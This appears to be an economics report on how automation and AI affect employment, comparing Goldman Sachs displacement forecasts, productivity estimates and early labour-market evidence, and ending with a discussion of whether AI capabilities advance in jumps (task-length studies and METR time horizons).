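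A later paper by the two gives somewhat different figures. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reports that displacement in automating industries came to 17 percent of jobs in 1947–87 and 16 percent in 1987–2016, while reinstatement fell from 19 to 10 percent. Because the first period is eleven years longer, displacement per year rose, from about 0.43 to 0.55 percent, while reinstatement per year fell from about 0.48 to 0.34 percent. Reinstatement slowed by almost as much as in the 2019 paper, but displacement accelerated less.

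As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 percent around 1850 to 17 percent around 1870. Farming was then a third of the economy. Yet overall demand for labour grew, because activity moved from farms to factories, which paid out a much larger share of their income in wages. Labour's share in industry also rose, from 47 to 55 percent by 1890. The move from manufacturing to services after 1987 did not raise demand for labour in this way, because labour's share is similar in both. An employment forecast for industrial robots that used an elasticity fitted to farm machinery would therefore have been far too optimistic.

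### New work

Reinstatement in these calculations is inferred from income shares. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller looked for new work directly in eight decades of job titles, which they linked to US census records. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, summarise the finding as showing that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. "Occupations" is a little too broad, since the new titles are mostly specialities within older lines of work. Economists at Goldman Sachs attribute about 85 percent of US job growth over the past 80 years to technology creating new positions.

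These totals are large, but they cover eighty years and don't show whether new work appeared as fast as old work disappeared. Autor and co-authors' data suggest that the balance between the two got worse. Until 1980, new work appeared mainly in production and clerical jobs with middling pay. Since then, it has appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. Autor and co-authors also used patents to distinguish inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from inventions that make its output more useful. The first kind reduces demand for the occupation's workers and the second increases it, but only the first effect has become stronger over the last four decades.

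In a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026, Acemoglu said that the balance between automation and new tasks was "different in every sub period". He said job creation outpaced destruction in the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s and has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s. His figures for 1947–87 show the two cancelling out, but they may average an early surplus and a later shortfall. If so, the apparent stability of those forty years depends on where the period ends. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist also on the podcast, was willing to use a single historical elasticity to forecast displacement by AI.

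The effect also depends on which part of a job a machine takes over. Neil Thompson of MIT gave two examples on the podcast. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job, pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers automated the least expert part of proofreading. The remaining work was harder, so there were fewer proofreaders and they earned more. An elasticity estimated from either occupation would have the wrong sign for the other.

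### Textiles, steel and cars

James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) shows that the effect of automation on employment can change sign within one industry. In the US cotton textile, steel and motor vehicle industries, employment grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, then fell even though productivity was still rising. During the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew.

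Bessen's explanation is that demand became saturated. In the early nineteenth century, cloth was so expensive that most people owned very few clothes, and they bought a lot more each time the price fell. Once they had plenty of clothes, cheaper cloth hardly increased sales.

The arithmetic is simple if labour is the only cost and prices fall in proportion to productivity. Employment is sales divided by output per worker, so for small changes:

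change in employment = (demand elasticity − 1) × change in productivity

With a demand elasticity of 1.5, doubling productivity halves the price and multiplies sales by 2^1.5, or 2.83. Each worker produces twice as much, so employment rises by 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same doubling of productivity multiplies sales by only 1.41, and employment falls by 29 percent.

The elasticity can fall from one value to the other even if what people want doesn't change. Suppose the demand curve is a straight line, with sales always equal to 100 − 80 × price, and the price starts at 1.

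| Output per worker | Price | Sales | Demand elasticity at that price | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.67 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 90 | 0.11 | 11 |

The first doubling of productivity raises employment by half, from 20 workers to 30. A forecaster who fitted an elasticity of employment with respect to productivity to this change would get +0.58 and expect 45 workers after the second doubling, but employment would fall back to 20. The forecaster could not have foreseen this by testing the early data for a structural break, because the demand curve never moves.

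Demand has to be more elastic for robots to add jobs than for Bessen's looms to do so. In his calculation, the price falls by the whole gain in productivity. But a firm has to pay for its robots, so in the earlier example automating 10 percent of the work lowered the price by only 3 percent, and the break-even elasticity was 4.3 instead of 1.

Bessen's mechanism applies to single industries. A country's total employment need not rise and fall in the same way, because people who spend less on cloth spend more on other things, and the makers of those things hire. Saturated demand in one industry therefore matters more for forecasts about particular occupations, such as weaving, than for forecasts of total employment.

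### Size and sign compared with Okun's coefficient

The estimated effects of robots don't clearly vary more than Okun's coefficient, though the units differ, so the comparison is rough. The estimated effect on US local employment varies by a factor of 2.3 between periods, and Owyang and Sekhposyan's rolling estimates of the Okun slope vary by about the same factor. There is better evidence for a change in the slope of about 30 percent around 1984. The estimated effect of robots on productivity changed by more than that, falling by half to three quarters within twenty years.

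The sign of Okun's coefficient has been more consistent than the sign of automation's effect on employment. Ball and colleagues found a negative Okun slope in all 20 countries they studied, and US estimates turn positive only in short periods without a recession. Estimates of automation's effect on employment are negative for exposed regions in the United States, about zero for Germany as a whole, and positive for the firms that buy the machines. The effect's sign also reversed over time in the industries Bessen studied.

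The likely reason is that the Okun slope measures how much of a fall in output turns into unemployment, while automation's net effect is the difference between two large effects, displacement and reinstatement, that nearly cancel. The Okun slope can vary, but it would take something unusual to make it negative, and an error in it makes a forecast wrong only in the same proportion. Moderate changes in displacement or reinstatement can multiply automation's net effect or reverse it. When reinstatement fell by 26 percent and displacement rose by 46 percent, the net effect went from −0.01 to −0.35 percent a year.

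A forecaster in 1987 who expected the post-war balance to continue would have predicted that changes in tasks would reduce labour demand by about 0.3 percent over the next thirty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that they reduced it by about 10 percent. The forecast would have been off by a third of a percentage point a year, and the error accumulates in one direction, as it does with an outdated figure for break-even growth. The estimate is of the wage bill, so part of the 10 percent was lower pay and only the rest was lost work.

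## What do forecasts for AI based on past technology predict, and how have they fared?

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs have forecast how AI will affect US jobs by estimating how much unemployment rose in the past when technology made workers more productive, then multiplying this elasticity by the productivity gain they expect from AI. They have published several versions since August 2025, and the differences between them show how much the forecast depends on the method.

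### The unemployment forecast

In August 2025, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimated that each percentage point of technology-driven productivity growth raises unemployment by 0.3 points, and that the effect disappears after two years. They expected generative AI to raise labour productivity by about 15 percent once firms have fully adopted it. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 1.5 points of growth a year, which would raise unemployment by 0.45 points (1.5 × 0.3). They reported this as half a point.

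The same arithmetic gives larger figures if firms adopt AI faster. The last column uses 0.4 instead of 0.3 because the bank later gave a range of 0.3 to 0.4.

| Years to full adoption | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Rise in unemployment at 0.3 | Rise in unemployment at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

*‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the forecast for the peak had risen to about 0.6 points, or a million people. That figure depends on how quickly the effect fades as well as on its size. A coefficient of 0.4 would produce it, but so could a coefficient of 0.3 with a slower fade. Suppose each point of productivity gain added 0.3 points to unemployment in the first year and 0.15 in the second. The effects of two years' gains would then overlap, and with annual gains of 1.5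 points the total would be 1.5 × 0.45, or about 0.7 points.

The bank also published two worse cases, which AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) describes. If firms adopt AI faster, or if AI displaces more workers than past technologies did, the peak doubles to about 1.2 points. If both happen, it is about 2.4 points, or roughly four million people. The simple formula gives these figures when the pace, the elasticity or both are doubled. The bank's downside case therefore allows for AI to do twice as much damage to employment, per point of productivity, as the technologies behind the estimate.

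The formula is less reliable for rapid adoption because it gives the same total unemployment at any speed. With a coefficient of 0.3, an extra 0.45 points of unemployment for ten years, 0.9 for five or 1.5 for three all come to 4.5 point-years. In Levy Yeyati's model, faster adoption also increases the total damage, because an economy can retrain only so many people at once. The three-year case is also a large extrapolation, since it adds 5 points a year to productivity growth that has averaged 2.2 percent over the long term. Briggs himself warned in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that the effects would be much larger if displacement came early in the ten years.

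### Why 7 percent became 9 percent

The bank also forecasts how many workers AI will displace, including those who quickly find new jobs. From August 2025 to March 2026, its forecast was 6 to 7 percent of US workers, or 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. By June 2026, it was about 9 percent, or 15 million people. The bank assumed a 15 percent productivity gain throughout, so the implied elasticity rose from 0.40–0.47 to 0.6.

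The main reason was a new definition. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), relying on a Seeking Alpha report, reports that the old estimate used the stock of unemployed workers and the new one uses the flow of workers out of their jobs. A clerk who loses a job in March and starts another in May is part of the flow, but isn't in a June count of the unemployed. That count also excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

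Under the new rule, each 1 percent of technology-driven productivity growth raises the job destruction rate by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over two years. Multiplying by 15 gives 7.5 to 9 percent, so the 15 million figure comes from the top of the range. The bank was more careful in its October note, which put displacement at "up to 9%" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

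This revision shouldn't be read as a darker view of AI. As with the apparent fall in Okun's ratio from 3 to 2, much of the change came from measuring something else. The two forecasts are also compatible, because the number of people out of work at any moment equals the number displaced each year times the average time they spend looking:

extra unemployment = share displaced per year × average years out of work

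Nine percent displacement over ten years is 0.9 percent a year. If displaced workers take six months on average to find new jobs, unemployment rises by 0.45 points, as originally forecast. If they take a year, it rises by 0.9 points, which fits Briggs's statement that the increase would stay below one point in any year. If they took two years, it would rise by 1.8 points with the same displacement. The historical record offers some guidance on how long people take, but a worker whose whole occupation is shrinking could take longer than one whose employer has closed.

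It is still unclear how Briggs and Dong derived the older figure of 6 to 7 percent. In August 2025 they described it as their baseline assumption, after assessing more than 800 occupations for features such as repetitive tasks and the consequences of errors. In January they wrote that it followed from the historical relationship between productivity gains and job loss. But the coefficient they had published in August, 0.3, gives only 4.5 percent when multiplied by 15.

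Briggs expects new jobs to absorb the displaced workers. On the podcast recorded in June 2026, Goldman Sachs put annual job creation in the United States at about 30 million and annual job destruction at about 29 million. A 5 percent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade, which matches the forecast displacement. Jan Hatzius, the Goldman Sachs chief economist, similarly guesses that unemployment in ten years will be close to its current level, which he gives as 4.1 percent. The required increase is small compared with normal turnover, but that doesn't mean job creation will rise when AI spreads. Acemoglu objected on the same podcast that no economic law makes creation keep up with destruction.

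Even if unemployment fell after two years, workers wouldn't necessarily have recovered their losses. In *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, a Chinese news report on the bank's June research, Bu Shuqing notes that workers displaced by technology tend to earn less in their next jobs and struggle to get back to their old pay.

### How the bank estimated its elasticity

The most detailed public account of the October 2026 note is also in Chinese. Zhao Ying, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, describes three methods.

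The first is a model of the whole economy that tries to isolate productivity changes caused by technology. In this model, each 1 percent gain in productivity raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at its peak, raises job loss by 0.5 to 0.6 points, and lowers the hiring rate by about 0.2 points. The hiring figure implies that a 15 percent productivity gain would reduce employment by about a further 3 percent.

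The second method uses industry data on total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Briggs used figures adjusted for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. In a slump, productivity drops because firms keep more staff than they need, which is known as labour hoarding. Without the adjustment, that drop would look like a technological setback that had raised unemployment. The industry estimates are almost the same as those for the whole economy.

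That agreement is somewhat reassuring about the method, though both estimates draw on the same kind of historical experience. The bank's public summaries don't give standard errors, so the ranges of 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6 can't be treated as confidence intervals. They also don't give the exact years behind each estimate or separate results for different periods. Separate results would be important because displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed after 1987. If the elasticity was low before then and high afterwards, an average would be a poor guide to either period.

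For the third method, Briggs chose 25 occupations that had lost many jobs to technology, including proofreaders, file clerks, travel agents, telephone operators and bank tellers. Their employment fell by an average of 25 percent in the five years after the technology arrived. Employment of photo processors fell by almost 60 percent as digital cameras spread. The bank treats these cases as an upper limit, which is sensible because it picked occupations already known to have lost many jobs. A fair sample would also include occupations where people expected large losses that never came.

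Job losses in these occupations came more from people leaving or losing their positions than from reduced hiring. The annual separation rate, which counts both resignations and dismissals, rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Briggs concludes that announced layoffs should be an early sign of displacement by AI.

### Displacement in recessions

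The bank's own results suggest that the coefficient is higher when overall unemployment is rising. Each 1 percent of technology-driven productivity growth then adds another 0.1 to 0.2 points to unemployment, which brings the coefficient to between 0.4 and 0.6. In the ten-year forecast, technology would then raise unemployment by 0.6 to 0.9 points, on top of the rise caused by the recession itself.

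Among the 25 occupations, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. Automation probably did not cause all of that extra loss. Employment in an average occupation falls by about 1 percent when unemployment rises by one point, so a weak economy alone could explain up to a quarter of it.

Briggs also points to routine jobs such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. Their share of US employment held steady in expansions, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards. The lack of recovery is stronger evidence than the fall, since many of these jobs are in manufacturing and would be lost in a recession anyway. On this view, firms learn how to automate a job during good years and cut it when sales fall.

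If that is right, a single elasticity averages over two different situations, as a single Okun slope averages over expansions and recessions. The forecast is also hard to test. Briggs would expect a strong economy with few layoffs before a wave of displacement, but the same conditions would occur if AI displaced few workers. A recession alone wouldn't settle the question, because layoffs rise in every recession. A better test would be whether occupations that use AI heavily lose more jobs than similarly cyclical occupations that don't, and whether those jobs fail to return.

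### How much will AI raise productivity?

Even a perfect elasticity would need the right productivity gain to multiply. Two papers from 2024 use nearly the same formula and reach very different answers. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, calculates the gain over ten years as:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

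Acemoglu takes about 20 percent for the first input, weighted by the value of the work, and 23 percent for the second. The saving in labour cost is 27 percent, an average from experiments with AI in writing and customer support. With labour at a little over half of costs, the gain is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Goldman's 15 percent is more than twenty times the ten-year figure.

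In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the formula and get results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. Inputs that look quite moderate come close to that median. If AI can affect 60 percent of tasks, half of them are worth automating, the saving is 40 percent and labour's share stays the same, the gain is about 6.4 percent over ten years. Each of the three new inputs is roughly 1.5 to 3 times Acemoglu's, so multiplying them gives a result almost ten times as large as his.

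Experimental results account for little of this disagreement. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an average productivity uplift of 23 percent in the academic studies that the bank compiled, while companies' own anecdotes suggest 33 percent. Both are close to Acemoglu's 27 percent. The larger differences are over how much work AI can do and how much of that work firms will find worth automating. Acemoglu's estimate of the share worth automating, 23 percent, came from a study of computer vision, where building a system for one workplace can cost more than the labour it saves. The development cost of a general model is spread across many firms and tasks, so the estimate may be much too low for current AI.

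Aghion and Bunel also forecast from earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, the gain is 1.3 percentage points a year. If it resembles the digital technologies of the late 1990s and early 2000s in the United States, the gain is 0.8 points. This approach avoids guessing the four inputs, but the result depends on which technology and decade are chosen. Electric power had been on sale since the 1880s, and factories took decades to reorganise around it. A forecaster who matched the first ten years of AI with the first ten years of electricity would predict a much smaller gain. Both examples are also technologies that eventually succeeded, and nobody knew in advance which decade would bring the benefits.

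The table applies the bank's elasticities, 0.3 for unemployment and 0.6 for displacement, to each forecast. The rows are only roughly comparable because Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, and output per worker would rise somewhat more as firms invest.

| Productivity forecast | Points a year | Rise in unemployment, points | Workers displaced in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
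| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Aghion and Bunel, electricity | 1.3 | 0.39 | 8% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 0.45 | 9% |

A forecast doubles if the elasticity is raised from 0.3 to 0.6, but it can grow more than twentyfold depending on the assumed productivity gain. For the United States over the next decade, uncertainty about how much AI will raise productivity may therefore matter more than any change in the elasticity from its historical value.

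The first row also shows how this method can go badly wrong. In June 2026 Acemoglu expected net job losses of less than "two to four percent" within five years. Losses close to that size would be several times what the table gives for his productivity forecast. His two forecasts are consistent if AI behaves like the "so-so technologies" that replace workers while barely lowering costs. In that case, an elasticity with respect to productivity would underestimate the job losses, because it predicts small losses whenever the productivity gain is small.

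### Predicting which occupations will lose

Michael Webb, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), used the past effects of robots and software to predict how AI would affect different occupations. Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each job. If many patents for a technology describe diagnosing disease, for example, occupations that involve diagnosing disease get a high exposure score.

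Webb first tested the method on older technologies, using US data for 1980–2010. Within the same industry, employment in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots fell by 9 to 18 percent relative to occupations at the 25th percentile. For software, the relative decline was 7 to 11 percent. Relative wages also fell, by more for robots than for software.

The tasks described in AI patents were done largely by well-educated people, such as laboratory technicians and chemical engineers. Robots, by contrast, had affected people with little education in manual jobs, and software had affected routine mid-level work. Assuming that the historical pattern of substitution would continue, Webb estimated that AI would narrow the wage gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles but leave the top 1 percent unaffected.

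Using text to locate the affected tasks has a reasonable historical test behind it. The direction of the effect, however, is taken from robots and software, so the patents provide no evidence that exposure to AI will reduce employment. Webb's patents also predate the large language models that firms use now. In December 2026, the bank saw drags on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Customer service is very different from the highly educated laboratory work that stood out in 2020.

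Later research tries to estimate the direction of the effect separately. In Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), Elsie Peng combines a score for how far AI can replace people in an occupation with an index of how far it can help them, from economists at the International Monetary Fund. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers do less structured work and have to visit sites, so AI is more likely to assist them. Peng finds that employment has fallen in occupations where AI is likely to replace people and risen in those where it is likely to assist them, so a single elasticity for all "exposed" jobs would average the losses and gains.

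### The job losses so far

In April 2026 Peng estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. This was the net effect of about 25,000 fewer jobs a month in occupations where AI can replace workers and about 9,000 more in occupations where it assists them. Peng noted that these estimates, which come from comparing occupations, don't fully capture hiring for data centres or the extra demand for labour from higher productivity and incomes. The true net loss was therefore probably smaller.

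The bank's estimate of jobs lost in industries affected by AI was about 11,000 a month by June and about 10,000 in October. Lichtenberg attributed the first decline to construction hiring rather than to a slowdown in office automation. By December, construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 above the level implied by the wider industry's trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in June. Much of this work ends when the buildings are finished, so it doesn't replace the lost office jobs for long. A historical elasticity also doesn't show when a construction boom will start and stop.

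If spread evenly over ten years, the forecast displacement of 15 million workers would be 125,000 a month. From May 2023 to October 2026, companies announced 208,000 layoffs that they attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. The comparison isn't a fair test, since announced layoffs leave out jobs that employers simply stop filling, and the bank expects most of the productivity gain to come later. Only a quarter of US workplaces reported using AI in December. But the comparison does rule out a tenth of the forecast displacement happening every year from the start.

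Companies' stated reasons for job cuts are a poor measure of AI's ability to replace workers. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, companies cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Changes in AI capability can't explain a thirtyfold drop in five months. Andy Challenger of the same firm has said that even where AI isn't doing people's work, it is taking the money that paid for their jobs. Such cuts result from AI spending, but a forecaster can learn little from them about how AI capability affects the demand for labour.

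### Few layoffs and little hiring

The predicted wave of AI layoffs didn't arrive in 2026. In September employers laid off 1.6 million people, about 1 percent of their staff, and hired 5.4 million, or 3.4 percent. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman expects a "low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" to last another year before displacement grows (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

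The historical comparison fits recent data poorly. In the 25 occupations that earlier technology hit hardest, the separation rate rose much more than the hiring rate fell, but in 2025 and 2026 the weakness was in hiring. Kaymak likewise finds that workers in exposed occupations take longer to find jobs but don't lose them faster. Briggs's explanation is that separations will catch up in the next recession. Another is that AI so far takes over parts of jobs, so employers can leave vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone. The two explanations imply different elasticities for the next few years, and they are hard to tell apart using data from an economic expansion.

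Slower hiring should affect young people first, because they are looking for their first jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest US payroll firm. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, they found that employment fell by 13 percent after late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. They adjusted this estimate for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, such as a fall in its sales. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

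National averages hide this kind of detail. The pattern resembles what happened with robots in Germany, where factories kept their existing staff and hired fewer young people. But the timing suggests that AI may not be the only cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which AEI cites, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. New graduates had also started to enter these occupations at lower rates. Other possible causes are the cutbacks at technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic and the rapid rise in interest rates in 2022. Gan's finding that similar white-collar occupations had been growing slowly since 2012 is another reason not to attribute the whole decline to AI.

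Forecasters can't directly apply a 13 percent fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI to the whole country. The figure is a difference between groups, so it could reflect a loss of exposed jobs or growth in other jobs. Some of the young people may also have found work elsewhere.

Unemployment among young technology workers shows how quickly such evidence can change. By August 2025, their unemployment rate had risen almost 3 percentage points since the start of the year. By June 2026 it was back in line with the rate for technology workers in general, but by December it was higher again. A forecaster who had fitted an elasticity to the August 2025 figure would have had to abandon it within a year.

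### What the national data can detect

The Budget Lab at Yale measured how the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should work in the occupations it can automate. Writing for Brookings, the researchers reported that the mix had been broadly stable over the first 33 months. Traders Union's later article *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports much the same result. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers or the internet, but AI use had no visible connection with employment or unemployment.

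This is good evidence against mass displacement before 2026 but weak evidence against Goldman's forecast, because the effects the bank claims to see are too small for the test to detect. A loss of 16,000 jobs a month is about 190,000 a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of US employment, which is much smaller than ordinary movements between occupations.

An ordinary error about immigration or retirement could also hide AI's effect on the unemployment rate, even if the forecast of that effect were correct. In March 2026 the bank expected unemployment to rise from 4.3 percent in January to 4.5 percent during the year. By November it was 4.0 percent, mostly because the labour force had stopped growing. The half-point difference is about as large as the entire rise that the bank predicts from AI over ten years. AI's effect is similarly hard to detect in monthly payrolls, because Bick's estimates of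 break-even job growth range from 15,000 to 87,000, a spread more than four times as large as the 16,000 jobs that Peng attributes to AI.

Comparisons between industries can detect smaller effects. In August 2025 the bank found no significant correlation between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment, layoffs, hours or pay. By October 2026 industries that used more AI had significantly higher unemployment, but the link with employment growth was still too weak to be sure of. In December the bank called both links significant. If AI were the cause, one would expect the links to strengthen in this way as firms adopted it.

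But the industries that use AI most are computing and publishing, which had other reasons to shrink after the pandemic. And like the regional estimates for robots, a comparison between industries leaves out any effect on the whole country, so it can't provide the national elasticity needed for the forecast.

The evidence is more useful against extreme short-run predictions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed with unemployment near 4 percent, and the five-year mark is in 2030. Even then, Goldman's prediction of a rise of about half a percentage point will be harder to judge. The best tests of it are whether displaced workers find jobs within a year, as the bank assumes, and whether a recession brings the job separations that older technologies produced.

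## Do AI capabilities advance in jumps?

A forecast that spreads AI's effects evenly over ten years assumes that AI improves at a fairly steady pace. If AI systems suddenly became able to do many kinds of work, workers could lose jobs faster than they could find new ones. But "discontinuous progress" can mean several things, and each would make the forecast wrong in a different way.

A jump in level is a one-off gain after which progress continues at its old pace, while a change in rate is a lasting change in that pace. An AI system's usefulness can also jump when its capabilities improve smoothly, because a system that gets slightly better every month may be useless to an employer until it is reliable enough.

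Suppose an index of AI capability normally gains 10 points a year. The table shows its total gain if it makes a one-off jump of 10 points, and if its yearly rate doubles instead.

| Years after the change | No change | Jump of 10 points | Rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 100 |

After one year, the jump and the faster rate give the same score, but a forecaster who mistook one for the other would be off by 10 points after two years and 40 after five.

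Thresholds can turn small gains in capability into large gains in usefulness. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 12 percent of such jobs (0.9^20). At 95 percent it completes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 82 percent.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and co-authors, 2022) listed abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors, 2023) replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. As a model grows, it may get each digit right only a little more often, while the share of sums with every digit right rises sharply. For employment, though, the all-or-nothing score is sometimes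 the one that matters, since a customer wants the whole invoice to be correct.

### Thousands of work tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of how AI progresses across ordinary work. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of 18,786 occupational tasks and kept the 63 percent on which an AI model estimated that AI could save at least 10 percent of the time. Their results so far cover 6,648 tasks. For each task, a model wrote short examples that contained all the information needed to do the work.

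Forty-one language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 then did the work, and five models answered each example. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation gave 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Sixty percent of answers reached that standard, and 27 percent got a 9, which meant they were better than an average worker's.

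Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length) + δ × model release date

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Task length is the time a person would need to do the task. The slope β measures how much harder longer tasks are for AI, and δ measures how fast newer models improve.

They estimate β at −0.27, a shallow slope. By their fitted curve, models succeed on about 63 percent of one-hour tasks and 57 percent of ten-hour tasks. They got −1.08 when they fitted the same kind of curve to earlier data on programming and research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. With that slope, a success rate of 63 percent on one-hour tasks would fall to 37 percent on ten-hour tasks.

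The slope of AI's success rate against task length determines what workers experience as AI improves. If it is steep, models nearly always fail on tasks beyond a certain length and nearly always succeed on shorter ones. As that limit rises, AI quickly goes from useless to competent for one group of workers after another. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the slope is shallow, AI gets somewhat better at everything at once, which they call a rising tide.

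The study's data look like a rising tide, with success rates improving by a similar amount at every task length. The curve relating success to task length has almost the same slope for the best models of 2025 as for those of 2023–24 (−0.28 and −0.27). Success on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Across lengths from five minutes to 24 hours, the gain was 8 to 10 percentage points a year. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did much better than smaller ones on short tasks but only modestly better on long ones.

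Success rates also ranged from 50 percent for legal tasks to 69 percent for the text-based parts of installation and repair, a smaller difference than one might expect. In about half of the 22 occupational groups, task length had no statistically significant effect on success.

If the trend continued, models would succeed on 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power so quickly.

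These results apply to a favourable sample of work. Every prompt included all the information needed, and the models only had to write text. They didn't have to find a missing file, work in a company's software or settle a disagreement with a colleague. Answers were also limited to 700 words, though one task in ten would take a person 25 hours or more. An answer that short might be an acceptable summary of a week's work without being a substitute for it. If raters accepted such summaries, the results would overstate AI's ability on long tasks and the slope would be too shallow.

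Errors in the raters' estimates of task length would also flatten the slope. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's data. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of work being tested. A single mistake can stop a program from running, while a manager may accept a report with one weak paragraph.

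Average success rates can also hide jumps. If AI suddenly mastered a different 1 percent of tasks each month, the average would rise smoothly even though each affected worker would see an abrupt change. A shallow slope rules out a wave of sudden gains that moves from short tasks to long ones, but not one that moves along some other measure of difficulty. Because only five models answered each example, the survey can't follow a task through every generation of models. The survey is good evidence against a sudden jump across office work as a whole between 2024 and 2025, but weaker evidence that no single occupation will have one.

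### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates this length, called the time horizon, by fitting a success curve for each model. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours.

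OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This supports the concern about averages, since for most of these tasks the model either had the ability or lacked it.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the pace has increased. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or growth of 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 times a year. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce a leap to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster, without any very large jumps. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more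 recent doubling time of four months, or growth of eight times a year.

Mertens and colleagues report an even shorter doubling time of 2.7 months for their office tasks, but that doesn't mean AI is improving faster at office work. In their equation:

doubling time = 0.301 × |β| / δ

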